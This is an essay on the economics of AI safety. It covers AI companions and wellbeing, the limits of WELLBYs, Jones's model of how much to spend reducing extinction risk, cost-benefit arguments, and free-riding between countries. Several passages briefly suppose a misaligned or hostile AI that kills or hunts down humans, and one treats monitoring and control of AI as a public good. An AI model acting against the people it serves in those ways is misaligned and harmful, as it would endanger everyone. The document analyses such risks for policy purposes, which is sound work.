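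Studies that follow people for longer can't establish what causes what. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing. People who kept up heavy use spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing, but the estimated effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on another year-long study, of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single survey question but did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling disconnected also predicted more chatbot use later, so some of the link between AI and loneliness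 probably comes from lonely people seeking out chatbots.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey, questioned 20,847 people in 2025 and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Personal use was significantly linked to symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Here too, depression might lead people to use AI, or AI might contribute to depression.

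AI at work looks more benign. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 6,238 employed Americans. People who used AI for more of their tasks were more satisfied with their lives, by 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra use, but were also somewhat more likely to feel lonely. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, however, reports that exposure to AI at work was weakly linked to lower life satisfaction among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. That study also counted algorithms that assign tasks and track workers, which are much less pleasant to work with than a program that drafts emails. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and found no sizeable harm from AI, but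 its data end before modern chatbots appeared.

These studies give some reason to worry about AI as a substitute for human company, but most of the measured effects are small. They provide very little evidence about the next few decades because the experiments lasted weeks, the products change every few months, and nobody has yet used an AI companion for that long.

The main problem is that researchers estimate the effect of AI by comparing people who use it with people who don't, while many of the harms in the argument for global public goods would reach both groups. If AI helped a dictator take power, people who had never used a chatbot would suffer as much as people who talked to one every day, and even a longer experiment would show no effect.

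### Life without paid work

There is much longer-run evidence about job loss, one possible consequence of AI. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups who live without ordinary jobs. Unemployment clearly lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the loss of income can explain. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of death in that year and an 11% higher risk 20 years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so the harm may be greater elsewhere.

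Retired people are usually satisfied with their lives, though. In one study, around 70% reported little change in wellbeing when they stopped working. Choice seems to make the main difference, because people forced to retire by illness or an employer do much worse. Money doesn't fully replace work either. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, even after very large wins. Chan and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income would help people who lose their jobs to AI but would be far from enough, because they would also need purpose, structure and some control over their situation.

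### Why $1,000 matters more to a poor person

Richer people tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but each extra dollar makes less difference than the one before. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so equal percentage increases in income go with equal gains in life satisfaction. Economists write this as *W* = *a* + *b* ln(*Y*), where *W* is life satisfaction, *Y* is annual income and ln is the natural logarithm. *b* measures how strongly satisfaction depends on income, and 0.3 is a reasonable value for illustration.

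Suppose AI makes the world richer, and that a government can give an extra $1,000 a year either to someone who lives on $1,000 or to someone who lives on $50,000:

- For the poorer person, log income rises by ln(2,000/1,000), or 0.69.
- For the richer person, it rises by ln(51,000/50,000), or 0.02.

The poorer person gains about 35 times as much. With *b* at 0.3, her life satisfaction rises by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.006 for the richer person. The richer person would need another $50,000 a year to gain as much.

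The total income AI generates is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves wellbeing. If AI added $1 trillion a year to world income, and this were split equally among a billion people living on $1,000 a year, it would produce about 200 million WELLBYs a year. The same money would produce only about 6 million if it went to a billion people living on $50,000 a year. This is an argument for spreading the gains widely even if nobody has a moral claim to a share.

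The log rule has important limits. It comes largely from comparing people with different incomes, some of whom may earn more because they are happier or healthier. People also compare themselves with their neighbours, so a raise that everyone receives may benefit each person less than a raise that only they receive. For *Expert consultation on the future of wellbeing research and policy*, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues (2026) asked 31 members of the World Wellbeing Panel open questions and found them divided about growth. Mahadea, writing about South Africa, thought people could not become happier unless incomes kept rising, while Rojas, writing about Mexico, thought national income contributed relatively little.

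The rule also breaks down at extreme incomes, which makes it unreliable for predicting the effects of explosive AI-driven growth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but people with no income don't have infinitely bad lives. At the other end, the rule implies that someone who rates her life at 7 on an income of $50,000 would need about $1.1 billion a year to reach 10. It also ignores everything besides income, so it would treat a worker as no worse off if she lost her job to AI but received her old salary from the state. Research on unemployment suggests that she probably would be worse off.

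Converting WELLBYs into money is equally uncertain. For a person on $30,000 a year, the log rule implies that one WELLBY is worth about $100,000 of income, nearly 20 times the figure implied by England's limit on medical spending. The gap exists partly because the health service can't afford everything that people would value. But estimates of the value of avoiding an AI catastrophe could vary just as widely, depending on which figure the economist chose.

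### Can the WELLBY measure harm over centuries?

Future people can't fill in surveys, so researchers have to guess their answers from those of people living now. That is reasonable for poverty or illness, which will probably feel much the same in 2100 as they do today. But nobody has lived in a society where AI systems do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions, so it is much less reasonable to guess how people in one would answer.

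Even if researchers could predict AI's long-term effects on wellbeing, they would have to decide how much weight to give them. Some wellbeing economists suggest discounting future WELLBYs by around 1.5% a year. At that rate, a WELLBY a century from now counts for about 23% of one today, and a WELLBY in 500 years counts for less than a thousandth. A permanent harm would therefore count for barely more than one that lasted 500 years.

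People also adapt. Chan and colleagues note that when unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even though their income and routine stay the same, probably because society no longer expects them to work. If AI put almost everyone out of a job, the shame of unemployment might fade in the same way, and average life satisfaction might recover within a generation. That recovery could be genuine. But satisfaction could also recover among people who had permanently lost their political influence, and a WELLBY calculation would then show little lasting harm from a change that many of us would consider a disaster.

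The scale may also shift over time. A person who rates her life at 7 is comparing it with her idea of a good life, and that idea could change greatly over a century. If AI cured most diseases, people might come to expect perfect health and still answer 7, so the surveys would not show the improvement. They could also fail to show a slow decline if people's expectations fell with it.

Wellbeing researchers disagree about how serious this is. The most common unresolved question in the 2026 consultation, raised by 14 of the 31 members, was what answers to wellbeing questions actually measure. Barrington-Leigh wrote that without better trials, "WELLBY frameworks rest on shaky empirical ground". Carol Graham thought critics exaggerated the problem, and Rojas pointed out that income is also hard to compare between people. Arie Kapteyn noted that researchers already have partial solutions, such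 as asking everyone to rate the same fictional person's life and using the answers to adjust for differences in how people use the scale. Researchers could repeat these questions every decade, but a life that seems comfortable in 2026 might seem deprived in 2126 for good reasons.

Finally, the definition of a WELLBY leaves open how to count people who are never born. Economists who use WELLBYs often ignore a policy's effect on the number of births. Otherwise, paying people to have more children might look like a better use of money than healthcare. This convention makes sense for ordinary budgets, but it gives strange results when the policy concerns human extinction, because it leaves out all the people whose births extinction would prevent.

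Suppose 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, at a life satisfaction of 7. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose 280 WELLBYs each, or about 2.2 trillion in total, ignoring people who would otherwise have been born. Now suppose an AI-supported dictatorship lowers everyone's life satisfaction by two points. With a constant population and no discounting, the world loses 16 billion WELLBYs a year, so after 140 years the dictatorship counts as worse than extinction.

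If we count the people who would have been born, extinction means losing 56 billion WELLBYs for every year that humanity would have survived, and it is always worse than the dictatorship. This figure assumes that a life at 0 on the scale is exactly as good as no life. If that neutral point were 2 instead, the annual loss would fall to 40 billion. Life-satisfaction surveys cannot settle where the neutral point lies or whether to count people who are never born, because they only cover people who are already alive.

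## What is it worth to people alive today to avoid an AI catastrophe?

Governments can put a value on avoiding a catastrophe without deciding how to count people who are never born. They already value small cuts in the risk of death when they consider a safer road junction or a limit on air pollution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same method to AI.

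### Putting a price on risk

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that cuts each person's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the measure would prevent one death. The value of a statistical life for this group is therefore $10 million. Economists usually estimate this value from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or from what they spend on safety products such as smoke alarms. US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more, and the Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million.

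At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. If the risk is spread over the next 20 years, each person could pay $5,000 a year to avoid it, or between 5% and 6% of GDP per person. Jones rounds this to 5%.

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. But the comparison shows only that people will accept large economic losses to avoid death, and Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

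The method extrapolates from what people would pay to avoid risks of perhaps 1 in 10,000 to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger. Like any measure based on what people would pay, it gives less weight to people in poor countries. It also covers only deaths, so the harm done by a permanent dictatorship would need a different measure, such as the WELLBY.

The main problem with the simple version is that it assumes spending $100,000 per person would remove the whole risk, when nobody knows how to spend money to do that.

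### Jones's model

To fill this gap, Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between ordinary consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. After some years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit she gets from consumption, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of the rest of her life if she survives. The factor β discounts that value slightly because it lies in the future. Each dollar of safety spending reduces what she can consume now but improves her chance of surviving.

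The next step is to say how spending affects the risk:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. *N* is the number of people paying and α is how effective their money is. Because of the exponential term, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

Jones starts with these values:

- The risk is 1%, and it arrives after ten years.
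- Money could remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

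| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lead people to spend less. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, people can stop sooner because most of that risk is already gone.

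Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the best share was at least 1% in 86.5% of the simulations.

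One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name an exact figure but said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next.

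### How much would the money have to achieve?

Jones's headline result is harder to defend than the simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000, so the spending would fail the kind of cost-benefit test that a transport department applies to crash barriers.

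The discrepancy seems to come from how the model handles time. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but counts the consumption people give up over ten years as if it were for only one. If we count all ten years and keep the other numbers the same, the best share falls from 15.8% to zero. It also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is a little under 3%. Far fewer of the simulations would favour spending 1% of GDP.

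There is still a case for spending, but it now depends on the risk being higher, or on spending reducing it more effectively, than Jones assumes. In the survey of machine-learning researchers that Bengio cited, the median estimate of the chance of an eventual outcome as bad as extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. If the risk over the next decade were 5%, the optimal spending under the corrected calculation would be about 8% of GDP.

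We can avoid the model altogether by asking how much a given sum would have to achieve. The United States has about 330 million people, so at $10 million per statistical life:

- $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 330,000.
- $100 billion a year for ten years is worth spending if it cuts the risk by 0.03 percentage points.
- 1% of GDP a year for ten years is worth spending if it cuts the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%.

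Spending $10 billion would very plausibly meet its target, since the field has been operating on only about $100 million a year. Jones has also called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify, but that requires much more confidence that researchers could use the money well. The target for spending 1% of GDP is nearly three times what that spending would achieve under Jones's own starting values.

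### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion without an economic model of this kind. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the standard methods of American government agencies. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Their calculation runs as follows:

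1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade.
2. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A programme costing less than $400 billion could lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
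4. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at a steep 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think the true reduction in risk is closer to 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

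The argument depends on its third step. The support for that step is a thought experiment in which readers imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The evidence for the pandemic measures is better, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century and that one cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

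The comparison of $646 billion with $400 billion also covers the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show whether each item is worth its cost. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list. More than 90% goes to pandemic measures, such as vaccine research and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. The programme could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI part achieved nothing. By their method, the $10 billion of AI work alone would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

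A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know how much the next dollar would achieve, which is usually less than the average dollar has achieved so far. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk and each of two measures would halve it. The first lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the second lowers it by only a quarter of a point because less risk remains. The same probably applies to AI safety. If better monitoring already catches most dangerous behaviour, a second way of catching it is worth less.

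Countries can justify spending more if they cooperate. On these cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, because all their citizens would be safer.

### Guessing the risk

Most of these calculations start from a guessed probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects estimates of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says 0%, Geoffrey Hinton says about 50%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says almost 100%. Safety spending to prevent extinction is wasted if LeCun is right, and it may also be wasted if Yudkowsky is right, unless it pays for something much more drastic than research.

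*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A system with its own goals might have reasons to help them instead. This is a fair reason to lower the estimate of risk, but lowering it to nearly zero would require great confidence that the system would behave well.

Estimates of what safety work can achieve are no firmer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the initial risk is higher. These reductions are far larger than those Jones assumes, but Gan says they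 follow from judgements about risk and are not estimated probabilities.

Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can't put reliable probabilities on outcomes. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed this problem in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh still wants governments to use cost-benefit analysis, because without it they would have no disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. He thinks uncertainty is a reason to spend more on prevention, since nobody can learn from an extinction and try again.

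Uncertainty about the danger may favour caution, but it does not by itself justify expensive measures. When it is unclear whether a project will work, there is reason to start small and test it. Governments could sensibly fund many small research projects and expand the ones that produce results, without waiting for agreement on the chance of extinction.

### Waiting for safety also costs lives

Counting only people alive today can also favour taking large risks with AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Building it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies

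(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People care about more than life expectancy, though. Most of us would refuse a bet with a 97% chance of death this afternoon, even if the prize were more than a thousand years of life. Bostrom's fuller models include discounting and the option of waiting while safety improves. In these models, the best delay is often a few months or years, and longer if the initial risk is high and safety research is making slow but steady progress.

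Jones had earlier asked what one-off risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He finds that they should accept a 33% risk if the benefit of income follows the logarithmic rule. If extra income loses its value faster, the figure drops to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from being richer. It rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because people care much more about dying than about whether cancer or AI kills them. Growiec and Prettner assume there is a limit to how good life can get, and find that it would often be better not to build such AI if nobody can remove the risk.

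These results matter most for proposals to slow AI down. During a 20-year ban, people would die waiting for better medicine, and Jones's spending model leaves out those deaths. Safety research that makes a system less dangerous without delaying it costs only money. Bostrom's argument gives people alive today an even stronger reason to want this research, because they would lose much longer lives if the system failed.

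### What future people add

So far the calculations have left out everyone who isn't born yet. Leigh shows what this omits by writing the value of the future as

*W* = E ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*

This expression adds up the benefit people get from consumption at each moment, with later benefits discounted at the rate ρ. E means an average over possible futures, and *S* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Consumption falls in a war or recession and later recovers, but extinction removes all later benefits from the sum. This is why Leigh puts extinction in its own economic category.

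As with WELLBYs, the result depends heavily on the discount rate. Economists often discount future income at 3% to 5% a year, but Leigh points out that applying 5% to human lives would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that the risk of extinction itself makes people more impatient. Someone who thinks everyone may be dead in 30 years has less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including prevention. That may help explain why societies spend so little on prevention, but it doesn't show that such low spending is right.

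Whether future people count is a moral question. The "total view" holds that extinction is worse because it prevents many good lives. "Person-affecting" views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't worse off. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value.

Counting future people makes the biggest difference to someone who thinks the risk is around 1% and hard to reduce. Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of someone alive today. This raises the average justified spending in the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP. With all ten years of cost counted, Jones's starting values justify no spending for people alive today alone, but between 2% and 3% of GDP once that generation is included. Someone who puts the risk at 5%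 already has enough reason to spend heavily without counting future people, and someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to spend either way.

If the future is long enough, the total view can justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley think this makes it useless as a basis for democratic policy. A government that followed the view strictly would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the possible reduction in risk, because the measures that best prevent extinction also save many people alive now.

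The exceptions are what they call "pure longtermist goods", which do a lot for humanity's long-run prospects but little for the present generation. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save only a tiny fraction of the people alive today, so it fails a standard cost-benefit test. (It would also probably be more useful after a pandemic than against a hostile AI that could come looking for the survivors.)

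Voters might still want to pay for refuges out of concern for later generations, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should count what they would pay as a benefit. The US Department of Justice has similarly counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

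Even people who give every generation equal weight may have other good ways to help the future. The usual argument for putting extinction first assumes that humanity would recover from any smaller disaster. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test this assumption against three models of how many children people have:

- If natural resources limit the population, survivors of a disaster have more land and income each, so they have larger families and the population recovers.
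- If social customs determine family size, survivors have as many children as before and the population stays smaller.
- If parents weigh the cost of children against their wages, a labour shortage can raise wages and persuade them to work more and have fewer children. A large disaster can then shrink the population by even more in the long run than it did at first.

Only the first model supports the assumption of recovery, and it fits modern societies poorly because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer.

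The same reasoning applies to saving lives today. Alexandrie and Eden consider a programme that spends about $5,000 on bed nets to save someone from malaria, and invests another $40,000 so that the extra person doesn't leave everyone else with less capital. In their preferred model, this makes the population permanently larger. Over an enormous future, each $100 would lead to about 1,000 times as many additional lives as an earlier estimate gave for spending on biosecurity. They warn against taking the figure literally, because it assumes that parents will keep making decisions in the same way indefinitely, whatever changes technology brings.

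Alexandrie and Eden's finding weakens the claim that preventing extinction must come before everything else, but it can strengthen the case for preventing AI disasters that humanity would survive. If an AI-designed virus killed half of humanity and the population never recovered, the loss would continue through every later generation. The finding leaves out harms such as a permanent dictatorship, because it compares how many people live, not how well they live. It also doesn't affect the argument based on present lives, which counts only the people a catastrophe would kill.

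## Why would companies and countries supply too little AI safety?

If safety work is worth as much as these calculations imply, someone should already be paying for it. The standard explanation for why funding may fall short is free-riding, but the size of the shortfall varies widely and may be quite small in some cases.

### What ten countries would buy

*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of economics lecture notes, explains how much of a public good to supply with the example of two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who are deciding how large a flat to rent. Suppose one more square foot costs $3 a month, and each of them would give up $2 for it. Neither would pay for it alone. But together they value it at $4, so both can be better off if they rent the extra space and split the cost. They should keep adding space until the next square foot is worth exactly what it costs to the two of them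 together. This is Samuelson's condition:

*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

*MB* is marginal benefit, the value each person or country places on one more unit, and *MC* is marginal cost, the price of that unit. Each person buys a private good such as chocolate until the next piece is worth no more to her than its price, so there is no need to add up different people's marginal benefits.

Suppose ten identical countries together spend *G* billion dollars on AI safety, and each values that total at 2 ln *G* billion dollars. An extra dollar is then worth 2/*G* dollars to each country, but it costs the country that spends it one dollar.

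- A country thinking only of itself pays as long as 2/*G* is more than 1, so it stops when *G* reaches 2. All ten countries make the same calculation, and together they spend $2 billion, or $200 million each.
- An extra dollar is worth 20/*G* to the ten countries combined, so the best total is $20 billion, or $2 billion each.

Every country would prefer the second outcome because, even after paying its share, it would be about $2.8 billion better off than in the first. But suppose nine countries have already paid their $2 billion each and the tenth is deciding whether to pay. Its contribution would raise the total from $18 billion to $20 billion, but it would gain only about $210 million from that increase. It does better by keeping the money, and the other nine are in the same position.

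The problem gets worse as the number of countries grows. A hundred such countries would still spend only $2 billion in total, although the best amount would be $200 billion. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand people can't, because each tries to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Within a country, the state can solve this through taxes. Voters choose between everybody paying and nobody paying, so no one can leave the cost of national defence to others. But there is no world government to tax countries for AI safety.

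A few willing countries can't necessarily fix the problem by themselves. Todd Sandler's UN presentation *Global Public Goods* (2023) points out that when some countries contribute more, others tend to contribute less. Suppose two of the ten countries agree to spend whatever is best for the pair, which is $2 billion each. The other eight see that the total is now $4 billion and stop paying. Each member of the pair then gets a net benefit of about $0.8 billion, down from $1.2 billion before the agreement. A group of three would do slightly better than with no agreement, with $1.6 billion each, but any member could get $2.8 billion by leaving and letting the other two pay.

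### When one country can pay for everything

Real countries are very unequal. Suppose one large country values safety spending at 12 ln *G*, and eight small ones value it at ln *G* each. The weights still add up to 20, so the best total is still $20 billion. Acting alone, the large country pays until 12/*G* equals 1, so it spends $12 billion. An extra dollar is then worth only about eight cents to each small country, so they pay nothing.

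In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson calls this a "privileged" group. He argues that if one member gains enough from the good to justify paying the entire cost itself, the group will probably get the good without any agreement or organisation. The large country still spends too little, because it ignores the benefit to the others. The nine unequal countries together lose only about $2 billion of net benefit by spending $12 billion when they should spend $20 billion, compared with a loss of about $28 billion for the ten equal countries.

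If the United States has the most money and a great deal to lose, it could supply most of the worthwhile safety research by itself, and everybody else would benefit for free. This possibility seriously weakens the claim that only global provision will work. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply safety unilaterally while pursuing their own interests, for example by setting and enforcing standards that preserve their lead. They also warn that doing so could make competition between those powers worse.

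If the United States is in this position, however, it should already be spending much more than it does. The estimates by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley are far above current spending, even though they count only the benefit to Americans. Free-riding between countries therefore can't explain the gap. Either the government thinks the risk is much lower than these estimates assume, or some domestic failure is keeping spending too low.

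Leigh offers two explanations in the lecture published by the Australian Treasury. A government gets credit for responding well to a crisis but has nothing to show for preventing a catastrophe. Individual voters also have little reason to study a danger they can hardly influence, so they free-ride on one another's attention as well as money. A treaty would not remove either problem, which suggests that persuading a single legislature could sometimes achieve more than negotiating a worldwide fund.

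AI may also fall between Olson's extremes. In some groups, no member gains enough to pay for the whole public good itself, but each is large enough that the others would notice if it stopped paying. The United States and China seem to form such a group, as do the handful of companies that build the most capable models. A member might keep contributing for fear that the others would give up if it withdrew, but Olson thought theory couldn't settle whether it would. Small groups are at least easier to organise than large ones. An agreement that needs every country's signature is especially difficult, because each country can refuse to sign until the others offer it better terms.

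### Sums, weakest links and best shots

These examples assume that a dollar spent on safety does the same good whoever spends it. For many public goods that isn't true. Suppose three countries put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort:

- If the good is summed, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the world gets 9 units.
- If it is a weakest-link good, as with keeping a shared network secure, the world gets 1 unit.
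- If it is a best-shot good, as with diverting a comet, the world gets 5 units.

If the least active country doubles its effort from 1 to 2, the weakest-link good doubles, the sum rises only from 9 to 10, and the best-shot good doesn't change.

Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety work in this way, and Sandler sets out how each kind of good tends to go wrong. Putting the two together, with a few additions, gives this table:

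| Kind of good | AI safety work | Why the world may get too little | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Joint safety standards, routine testing, incident reports | Each country leaves the work to others | Agreed shares of the cost, matching grants, penalties for staying out |
| Weakest-link | Monitoring wherever people build or use AI, guarding copies of a dangerous model | Some countries can't afford it or don't bother | Money, equipment and training for those that lag behind |
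| Best-shot | A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended | Leading countries duplicate each other's work or wait for each other | Large grants to the strongest teams, and coordination between them |

Inequality between countries helps to supply a best-shot good, because a rich country can afford a large research programme, but it makes a weakest-link good harder to supply. A fund that divided its money evenly among all countries might therefore work well for monitoring but poorly for finding a breakthrough. Even best-shot research needs more than one attempt, since nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed.

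Some of these classifications are debatable. Blomquist and colleagues treat safety standards as a summed good, but they also worry that developers will move to wherever the rules are loosest. If moving is easy, the loosest rules determine how safe everybody is, and standards are closer to a weakest-link good. Monitoring may be less of a weakest-link good than its classification suggests. Only a few countries currently have the chips and money to build the most advanced systems, so a country without them is hardly a weak link in preventing loss of control. It could become one as these systems get cheaper, and it may already be one for misuse, since a criminal can run an open-weight model almost anywhere.

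A task can also change from one kind to another. Inventing a reliable way to control a powerful AI system is a best-shot problem, since a single laboratory could solve it. But the invention protects the world only if every developer of such systems uses it, which is a weakest-link problem. A privileged group may be enough to produce the invention but is much less likely to be enough to ensure that every developer adopts it, even if the laboratory can safely share what it found.

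### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link good. As long as one country had smallpox, every other country had to keep vaccinating people in case the disease returned. By the mid-1960s, about 30 countries had recently stopped transmission, but smallpox persisted in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, reports that the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967 with a budget of only $2.4 million a year, which member countries funded according to a fixed scale.

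The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year until 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. International donors paid $98 million in total, and the countries that still had smallpox paid about $200 million. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* puts the value of eradication at around $1,070 million a year. Industrialised countries save about $350 million a year on vaccination alone, so the donors as a group recovered their money in under four months.

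Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that the eradication campaign struggled to raise money even though its benefits were more than 400 times its costs, and concludes that success was not inevitable. In theory, free-riding should hardly have mattered. Once every other country was free of smallpox, the last one could end its own vaccination programme by eliminating its remaining cases, so it had a strong incentive to do so. Some countries couldn't do this without help, but the rich countries' savings were large enough to justify paying the entire cost of the campaign.

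That history weakens the reply based on privileged groups. Several countries had enough to gain from smallpox eradication to pay for it alone, yet the campaign still had trouble finding donors. Funding for AI safety could be even harder to find, because the benefits of ending smallpox were much easier to predict than the benefits of, for example, paying for AI monitoring in poor countries.

The ozone layer needed a different solution, because protecting it is a summed good. Every tonne of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in fridges and aerosol cans, did roughly the same damage wherever it came from. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.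 If the United States alone had cut its CFCs, its estimated benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. It was therefore a privileged group of one, but cooperation was worth more than twice as much to it as acting alone.

The treaty also changed other countries' incentives. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries could no longer enjoy the treaty's benefits without any drawback. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

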